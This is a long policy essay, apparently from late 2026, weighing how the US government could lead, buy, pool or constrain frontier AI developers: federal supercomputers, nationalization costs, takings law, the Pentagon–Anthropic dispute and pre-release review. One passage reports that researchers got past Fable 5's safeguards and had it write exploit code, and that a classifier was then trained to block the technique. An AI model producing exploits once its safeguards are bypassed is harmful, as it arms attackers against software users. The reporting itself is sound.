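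Lux is the best evidence for this view. It opened to scientists less than 13 months after its announcement, while El Capitan took more than five years from contract to first ranking. The comparison overstates the partnership's speed, because Lux is a much smaller machine made of standard servers, and El Capitan needed a chip that did not yet exist. AMD and the department had also hoped to have Lux running in early 2026, though a year is still quick for a national laboratory.

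Argonne's experience is less encouraging. In July 2026, nine months after the Solstice announcement, the laboratory asked companies how they might build, operate and finance a center with 100,000 chips on its campus. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips, but that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. The proposed center has the same size, site and chip supplier as Solstice, so it may be the same machine, still without financing. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who once worked at the Energy Department's computing center in Berkeley, had found it unclear who was paying for Solstice.

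Investors will want something in return for their $6 billion. Argonne wants to largely avoid using taxpayers' money and has invited outside organizations to sponsor or reserve capacity, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Federal scientists can't use chips that are reserved for paying customers. Half of Lux's time is already reserved this way.

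Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, argues that such deals show the state has weakened. In the 1940s, he writes, Washington used contractors but seized the land, set the agenda and controlled the patents. Under Genesis, in his view, it is just another customer for technology that it doesn't own, control or understand. He notes that the order makes its instructions "subject to available appropriations" six times.

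Zhang is right about the money, but he overstates the rest. The phrase about appropriations is standard in executive orders, because a president can't spend money Congress hasn't provided. Buying computers from companies isn't a retreat either, since HPE and AMD also built El Capitan. The laboratories understand these machines well and often help design them. But control over their use has changed. The NNSA controls all of El Capitan's time, while the department controls about half of Lux's. Its share at the proposed Argonne center would depend on a contract that nobody has signed.

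That loss of control matters little to a fusion researcher who needs a few hundred chips for a week, but it would matter a great deal to a government AI program, which might need every chip at once for months and whose largest competitors could be the vendor's best customers. The government could write exclusive use into the contract, but it would then have to pay for the whole machine, which these partnerships are meant to avoid.

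Lockwood, who left the laboratories for Microsoft, is more pessimistic about federal AI in general. He argues that the government will never catch up, because paying customers push companies harder than scientists push a laboratory. If Frontier is a year late, scientists wait to run their simulations, but a company whose cluster is late can lose a fortune. He also thinks that unstable budgets damage partnerships and drive away staff, and that only the government considers 50 megawatts large. His argument explains fairly well why the laboratories fell behind, but it is too strong as a forecast. The pressure on a laboratory depends on what Congress and the president want from it, and they have never asked one to build the leading AI cluster.

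### Land, power and data

The federal government owns land that AI developers need, where they could build data centers without a long search for a site. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Paducah in Kentucky. All four have a nuclear history, so they already have security staff and neighbors who are used to large federal projects.

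Some federal sites also have unusually strong connections to the grid. The Paducah plant, which enriched uranium until 2013, was designed for a peak load of about 3 gigawatts, three times the capacity of Colossus 2. A developer could not simply connect there today, because the utilities have found other uses for the electricity and some of the equipment is old. But upgrading an existing connection is usually easier than getting permission for a new one. The Tennessee Valley Authority, also federally owned, has more than 30 gigawatts of generating capacity and already supplies power to xAI's first cluster in Memphis.

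These sites could help most with delays that money alone can't remove. The fast schedule for a $50 billion cluster depended on having a suitable site with power, and a federal program could prepare one of its own before Congress finished the appropriation. The department is offering the land to private companies, so the best plots might be taken if a federal program started in a few years. A lease could reserve part of each data center for federal use, much as the Lux agreement does.

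Federal data is a more specialized advantage. NASA has over 150 petabytes from telescopes and spacecraft, and the Department of Veterans Affairs holds health records and genetic data from the Million Veteran Program. Companies can't easily reproduce either collection. This data could give the government the best models in astronomy or some branches of medicine, but it probably wouldn't much improve the general reasoning and coding abilities that put a frontier model ahead. Medical privacy laws also limit how freely an agency could use the health records for training.

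The government's position is strongest in nuclear weapons. It has the results of more than a thousand explosive tests, and almost everyone who may legally study them works for the government or its contractors. No private developer could lawfully train a model on that material without federal permission. Even there, the laboratories have worked with private developers. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for weapons scientists to use, and Anthropic worked with the NNSA on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear technology. In both projects the company supplied the general-purpose model, while the government supplied the secret information and the people who understood it.

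## Buying, combining or taking over private developers

A government that took over a leading developer would not have to outbid it for staff or chips, but how much control it gained would depend on the form of the deal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For the question of who leads, a finer division is more useful:

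- With a minority stake, the government has only the votes, board seats or vetoes that come with its shares.
- With majority ownership, it can normally choose the directors, who choose the managers.
- In a compulsory takeover, it takes the company or its assets whether or not the owners agree, permanently or for a time.
- With pooled computing under federal direction, the companies may stay in private hands, but a federal project decides what their chips train.

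### The price of half a company

In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make half the company worth $700 billion. The first part of the round closed in November at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, so half would now cost $625 billion.

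Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. They reached a record $122.18 on December 3, valuing the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Eight days earlier, they had fallen to $73.85. Half of Anthropic would have cost a government about $490 billion at the lower price and $815 billion at the higher one.

| Company and date | Value | Half | 9.9%, the government's share of Intel |
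|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sought in September | $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | $139 billion |
| OpenAI, November financing | $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | $124 billion |
| Anthropic, low of November 25 | $0.99 trillion | $490 billion | $98 billion |
| Anthropic, high of December 3 | $1.63 trillion | $815 billion | $161 billion |

These figures probably understate the cost. Anthropic's employees hold options and other awards that will become shares later. On the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.75 trillion including future ones, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the December 3 price, half of all existing and future shares would cost about $1.1 trillion. Buyers of whole companies also usually pay well above the market price, because owners who don't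 need to sell can hold out.

The government also couldn't simply buy half of Anthropic on the stock exchange. The company sold 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, about 8% of those that now exist (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the rest belong to employees and earlier investors, many of whom can't sell yet. Buying newly issued shares would cost even more, because the company keeps the money and becomes more valuable. To own half of a $1.25 trillion company that way, the government would have to put in another $1.25 trillion.

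Buying half of OpenAI would therefore cost as much as 7 to 12 years of the construction that one developer might need for research and training. This comparison understates the case for buying, because a purchase also brings the staff and existing models, and the government could later sell the shares. If it borrowed $625 billion at 5%, the interest would be about $31 billion a year, less than the yearly cost of the construction. The purchase would be politically difficult because the budget would normally record all $625 billion as spending at once, and members of Congress would have to defend that amount.

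They would also have to keep funding the company. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* puts Anthropic's commitments at nearly $900 billion. Investors already account for these bills when valuing the companies, so adding them to the purchase price would count them twice. Investors also expect customers to pay most of the bills. If a new federal owner moved chips from customers to research, revenue would fall while the commitments remained. OpenAI's commitments average roughly $190 billion a year, more than the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would amount to today.

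A market crash would make private developers cheaper to buy. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for taking over developers that investors abandon. OpenAI's annualized revenue ended November at $50 billion, almost 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, but it also reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't close to collapse. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, rejected any rescue in November 2025, writing that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace one that failed. He was right that the country could manage without any one of them, but the sale of a failing developer might be the government's cheapest chance to acquire a frontier research team, if the team hadn't already left.

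### What a minority stake controls

Officials most often mention the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel as a model. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. The money came from chip subsidies and a related defense program that Congress had already funded, so the administration didn't need a new appropriation. The same amount would buy 0.7% of OpenAI or 0.5% of Anthropic.

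The deal has gone very well as an investment. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and President Trump said he "should have asked for more", according to Malay Mail (2026). But it gives the government almost no control, because the government has promised to vote with the board and so can't use its shares to decide what the company makes.

Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump rejected nationalizing the frontier developers when TIME asked him about it on September 28. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) valued that stake at $42.6 billion using OpenAI's March valuation. At the November valuation, it would be worth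 $62.5 billion. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

A stake of this size might even make the government less willing to restrain a developer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion, so the government would gain financially from helping the company grow. An order to pause training would cost the Treasury money. Sixty billion dollars is less than 1% of annual federal spending, too little to decide policy by itself, but an administration that advertised the stake's rising value would be reluctant to do anything that would lower it.

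The government can get some control over a company while buying little or none of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel took over US Steel in 2025, Washington approved the sale on condition that the government receive a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government veto a model release or the start of a very large training run. The government could use this veto to slow or redirect the developer's work, but not to make it start a new project.

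### Half the votes

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares and eventually pay dividends to every American. He introduced a bill to create the tax and fund in June 2026. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters (Fortune, 2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the fund owned a share of only the AI business. At current values, the tax would transfer about $1.4 trillion from the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic.

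Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's writing and art, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the proceeds. He also wants the government to have voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, which he says would let it block harmful decisions and push for better ones.

Equal board representation would let the government block a training run, but not order one that the other half of the board opposes. Sanders doesn't claim otherwise, and he shows no interest in having the government design models. His plan would give the government a strong veto at every covered company at once, which is more influence than it would get by buying one company outright.

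The plan might also make the companies poorer. OpenAI loses money and pays for its growth partly by selling shares. Investors who had just watched Congress take half the company would want a lower price, or a promise that it wouldn't happen again, before buying more. If they refused, the fund might have to supply the capital, and the government would be buying shares after all. Fortune (2026), published before the bill, called a federal stake in companies with such losses "a bailout in a blazer", though it conceded that the tax would collect the shares first.

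Even buying a clear majority of a developer's shares might not give the government control. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors while holding only about a quarter of the equity. Before its listing, Anthropic gave the right to choose most of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. A federal buyer would have to negotiate a change to these arrangements, or Congress would have to override them.

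### Taking a company without its owners' consent

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and they disregard changes in value that the taking itself caused. An administration therefore couldn't lower Anthropic's share price by threatening to take over the company and then pay the lower price. After the Army took over a laundry company's plant in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry* (1949) that the owners could also claim for the value of their customer relationships. A developer's owners could make a similar claim for customers and trained models, which are worth much more than its desks and servers.

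Compulsion thus does little to reduce the price, but it stops owners from holding out and can postpone payment. The government may take property first and let the owners sue for compensation. A permanent appropriation covers court judgments, so the takeover wouldn't have to wait for a spending bill.

A government takeover would first need a law, however. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor stopped it. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

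Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, on uncertain ground when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and rejected the idea. A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would probably lose for the same reason. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The draft law still contains an older provision for seizing plants that refuse military orders, but it covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and courts might not accept its use against an AI laboratory.

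*Youngstown* limits only the president, so Congress could still authorize a takeover. In 1916 Congress gave Woodrow Wilson authority to take over transport. He took control of the railroads in December 1917, and the companies got them back in 1920. A similar law for AI developers is conceivable in a war. It isn't conceivable in the current Congress, and Trump could veto it in the next one.

It is less clear whether the government would have to compensate companies for Sanders's tax. The government doesn't compensate people for ordinary taxes, and courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking, but a demand for half the stock of a few companies looks much like a taking. The Constitution also requires "direct" taxes, which include taxes on property, to be divided among the states by population, which would be absurd for a tax on a handful of companies. Supporters could argue that this is a tax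 on doing business in a particular form, which is exempt from that rule. No court has decided a case much like it, so the outcome is hard to predict with confidence.

### Pooling the computers

Merging the companies might give one project more computing power than any of them has alone. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that consolidation would multiply the computing power available to the largest project by four or five, even without any new capacity. They thought training runs would then reach a given size about a year sooner.

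The multiplier depends on how concentrated the chips already are. If the largest developer has a fifth of the total, combining all the chips gives the project five times as many as that developer has. If it has a quarter, the project gets four times as many. How much time this one-time jump gains depends on how quickly private runs are growing. If they grow fivefold a year, a four- to fivefold jump equals 10 to 12 months of growth. If they grow 2.5 times a year, it equals a year and a half or a little more.

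The estimate assumes that the merged project could use the same proportion of its chips for its largest run as a single company does. One reason to doubt this is that much of the other companies' capacity is rented to customers, and taking it would interrupt hospitals, banks and other software companies. If the government requisitioned the capacity, some of these customers might have no claim against it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, and the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation, reasoning that the government had frustrated its contract but not taken it. If the government instead owned a cloud company and broke its contracts, the company would probably owe damages.

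Hardware is another reason. In an ordinary training run, the chips repeatedly share their adjustments to the model's parameters, and all of them wait for the slowest one. Mixing Nvidia chips with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips makes this much harder, because the chips use different software and networks and run at different speeds. Berg and Ho left TPUs out of their hardware count, although TPUs made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

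To see how much these two problems could matter, suppose there are 100 units of computing power, and the largest developer has 20 and uses 60% of them, or 12, for research and training.

| What the project can use from the other 80 units | Total for research and training | Multiple of the largest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as at the largest developer | 60 units | 5 times |
| 30%, because more of it serves customers | 36 units | 3 times |
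| 30%, and 25 of the units are incompatible | 28.5 units | 2.4 times |

The 30% is an illustrative guess. If it is right, then at fivefold growth pooling would gain six to eight months instead of a year.

A merged project could still use incompatible chips by giving them different jobs. It could train on Nvidia chips, run its experiments on TPUs, and use the rest to generate practice tasks or serve customers. Anthropic already uses all three kinds, and Google trained one of its first Gemini models across several data centers. So the last row understates the project's total research capacity, but is more realistic about its largest single training run.

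The government may be able to pool computing power without buying any developers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that frontier training elsewhere would become impossible. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

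Sharing knowledge could help a merged project as much as sharing chips. The project could combine the developers' secret methods and stop duplicating experiments within weeks, even if the developers used different hardware.

### Whether the researchers would stay

The government can take over a company's shares and buildings, but the employees can still quit. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher could leave and immediately start work at Google.

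OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company but could not keep Sam Altman out as chief executive. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days.

A federal owner might face a similar revolt, though the comparison isn't exact. Altman was popular, the staff were about to sell shares at a high price, and the board barely explained itself. Employees might react more calmly to a law that Congress had debated for months. They would also have fewer places to go if the government took over every frontier developer at once than if it took over one while the others were hiring. Even after a complete takeover, they could join foreign companies, join new start-ups or retire early. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that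 Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, so early retirement is a realistic choice.

How the government took over would affect employees' incentive to stay. If it bought half of Anthropic and left the rest trading, employees would keep the unvested awards that now give many of them a reason to stay. If it bought the whole company, it would have to replace those awards with cash of similar value. Sanders's tax would be worse for employees than either purchase. If the company paid it by doubling the number of shares, each share would lose about half its value and most options would lose more, unless Congress made an exception for staff.

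Some employees might welcome a federal owner. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Others joined Anthropic because they trusted its founders to be careful, and wouldn't extend that trust to whoever won the next election. A secret project would also lose some foreign researchers who wanted to stay. The government could probably keep most of the staff if it paid them, left their managers in place and changed little, but then it's less clear what it would gain from the takeover.

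### What competition is worth

Thierer mainly objects that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, when nobody knows in advance which will work. Competing companies try several approaches at once. Recent history partly supports him. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, and its rivals copied the idea within months. If all these companies had already belonged to one laboratory whose leaders preferred another approach, the idea might have taken longer to develop.

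But rivalry also has costs that his argument leaves out, such as duplicated experiments. A merged project could also still run competing teams. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would succeed. One organization can do this when it has enough money and a deadline, though it tends to stop once its leaders favor one approach.

Whether a merger speeds up progress depends largely on how long it lasts. If pooling brings progress forward by one year, and the loss of competition then slows progress by 20%, the merged project will be ahead of where the separate companies would have been until five years have passed. If pooling gains only six months, the advantage lasts two and a half years. The 20% is only an illustration, but a loss that grows each year will eventually exceed a one-time gain. A merger might therefore make sense as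 a short emergency measure but be a mistake if it became permanent. Governments sometimes give companies back, as Washington did with the railroads, but a merged laboratory would be harder to divide into rivals because its staff would have learned each other's secrets.

Socialists disagree about what public ownership would achieve. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than the half stake Sanders proposes, and Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, has also argued for nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed the technology to cheapen labor and concentrate power, so a new owner would change nothing. That conclusion is too strong, because a majority owner can order a different design, but the criticism is fair if the owner never does so.

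### Owning a developer and leading one

A state that bought a majority of OpenAI or Anthropic but let the managers decide what to train would not lead in the sense used here, even if the company had the best model. The US government had this kind of ownership of General Motors after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009, when the Treasury held about 61% of the shares. The Obama administration had already forced out the chief executive, but it then promised to stay out of daily decisions and largely did, so the company still designed its own cars.

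The government can keep a company's managers and still make the decisions. Truman's order kept the steel companies' presidents as operating managers for the United States but required them to follow the commerce secretary's directions. Contractors likewise run the weapons laboratories, while the government sets their goals. Control depends on whether federal officials can order a training run that the managers oppose, or forbid one that they want, and whether they use that power to set the direction. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board authorized by Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. If that board also chose the project's goals, the government would lead even if every researcher still worked for the same company.

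By this standard, the stakes Trump might take and the half Sanders proposes would not put Washington in the lead. A compulsory takeover or a majority purchase could do so if Congress passed the law, enough researchers stayed, and officials directed the work. Neither the purchase price nor the Constitution makes that impossible. The argument that Washington could only redirect and slow private developers is therefore wrong, because it could also take them over. But no such law is close to passing, and the president who would have to sign it has said he doesn't want to nationalize anyone.

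## Redirecting and slowing private development

A government can forbid a training run that it could never carry out itself. To lead in frontier AI, the US government would have to match a private developer's chips, staff and methods at about the same time. It could constrain that developer with legal authority, a way to check compliance, and a penalty the company wants to avoid. The company would bear most of the expense, through lost sales or idle chips.

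Regulating frontier AI developers would take far less federal money than matching their spending. CAISI, the center that tests frontier models, costs $10 million a year, while one leading developer might spend 5,000 to 8,500 times as much on construction for research and training. A regulator that had to license and inspect every developer would need far more than CAISI has. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, spends roughly $1 billion a year, but even that is only 1–2% of one developer's estimated construction costs.

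An order restricting an AI developer can cost the Treasury almost nothing and still do serious harm to the people who were using its product. It can also fail, if the developer wins in court or would rather lose the government's business than obey. In 2026 the government tried several kinds of constraint on frontier developers, with mixed results.

### Purchasing conditions and priority orders

The mildest way to redirect a developer is to attach conditions to government purchases. An agency can specify in a contract which tests a model must pass, where the data must stay, and which uses the supplier must allow. This needs no new law, but a company can decline the contract, so the agency's leverage depends on how much the company wants the work.

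Security requirements often work the same way. A developer that wants to serve classified networks needs cleared staff and approved systems, and an agency could demand stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters. The developer's main research may hardly change if it can meet these conditions with a separate government version, but a rule on how it protects parameters during training would affect everything it builds.

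Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a supplier to accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders. An agency could use this power to reserve time on a cloud company's chips. The government still pays, and the act protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays.

A priority order under the Defense Production Act probably couldn't make a developer change a model. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale. The act also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, but no court has decided whether that power covers training an AI model. Most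 of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It did not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use", and the company refused.

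In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Hegseth carried out only the first, issuing a formal determination on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

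Hegseth had also designated the company under a second statute, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27 | September 25 |
| Statute | Section 3252, on defense procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
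| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld it, 2–1 |

Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" in criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that the broader law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the majority opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the court's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product.

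That reading would give the government a lot of power over suppliers. National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company merely because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that officials could use it against any contractor that openly enforces a restriction they dislike.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases aren't many, but the split between the judges and the breadth of the ruling make the forecast plausible.

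The ban changed what the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon began removing Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break in February. It is much less clear that the ban changed what Anthropic builds, since the company kept both restrictions. The $200 million contract would have paid for about four days of Anthropic's computing at its rate for the first half of 2026. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), a claim no court has verified. Even so, the company went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A smaller supplier that depended on defense contractors might have given in.

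### Chip exports, permits and electricity

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before exporting advanced chips. These export controls are meant mainly to slow Chinese developers. They do little to slow a company that trains its models in the United States, and may help it by leaving more chips for domestic buyers. However, they limit where American companies can build, since a large data center in the Persian Gulf needs export approval for its chips.

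Export law also covers technology, and the government can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but a year later it used export controls against an American model.

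Permits are a weaker federal tool because local governments decide on zoning, states issue most air permits, and state regulators and utilities handle most new customers' grid connections. Washington could withhold federal land or delay projects that need its approval, but many data centers need no federal approval. Blocking construction would also take time to have an effect, because existing clusters would keep running. Federal policy now mostly favors faster construction, as in the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3.

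### The June order on pre-release review

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 on reviewing new models, but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 let the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

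The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
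3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, and may give the government early access.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public does.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But it leaves intact agencies' existing legal powers, including export control.

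### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the federal government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

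A public authority therefore caused the suspension, though it didn't order the company to cut off Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

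The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, technical staff to work beside its evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for their tests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

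Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make the problem look small, but the main facts are clear enough. Users lost access to a model within hours of one letter, and the government got changes to the product and better access to later models. The letter didn't stop any training, although research may have slowed while foreign staff couldn't use the company's best models.

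The government used milder pressure on OpenAI two weeks later. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before an American launch. OpenAI planned to start with about 20 partners, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The framework in the June order didn't exist yet, so OpenAI described the phased release as a transitional arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

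OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, after making what Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The request was formally voluntary, but Tom's Hardware reports that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. After what had happened to Fable, OpenAI could reasonably expect worse if it refused, which suggests that a government may need to use a harsh power only once to get companies to comply with later requests.

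### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29 imposes less on the companies than the summer's interventions did. Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the agreement seems to have no legal force, and Trump has described it as the industry regulating itself.

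The accord might still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and knowingly breaking a public promise about safety could count as deception. The commission would have to prove that consumers relied on the promise or were likely to, and nobody appears to have tested this argument on the accord.

It is hard to credit the accord with any particular change so far. Anthropic agreed in October to an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei had committed to using outside evaluators on September 12, more than two weeks before the accord was signed.

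On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. El Cronista lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. All of them have other demanding jobs. Trump's announcement didn't specify the group's authority, and the group has no announced role in enforcing the accord.

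Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, and that it won't be a research laboratory. The report is due around February 1, counting from the announcement, so the lack of results in early December is little evidence of whether the group will succeed. Clayton has said the group will review existing law and consider what Congress could do. It could prepare real constraints, but for now it coordinates the use of powers that others hold.

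### Pauses the companies chose

Developers also slowed themselves down in 2026 without a government order. The table separates those delays from the ones that Washington caused.

| Delay | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Federal government | Foreign access, and in practice all public access | June 12 to July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | General release | About two weeks |
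| OpenAI's summer pause | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, after a security incident | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Began in September |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage | At least six weeks, from November to January |

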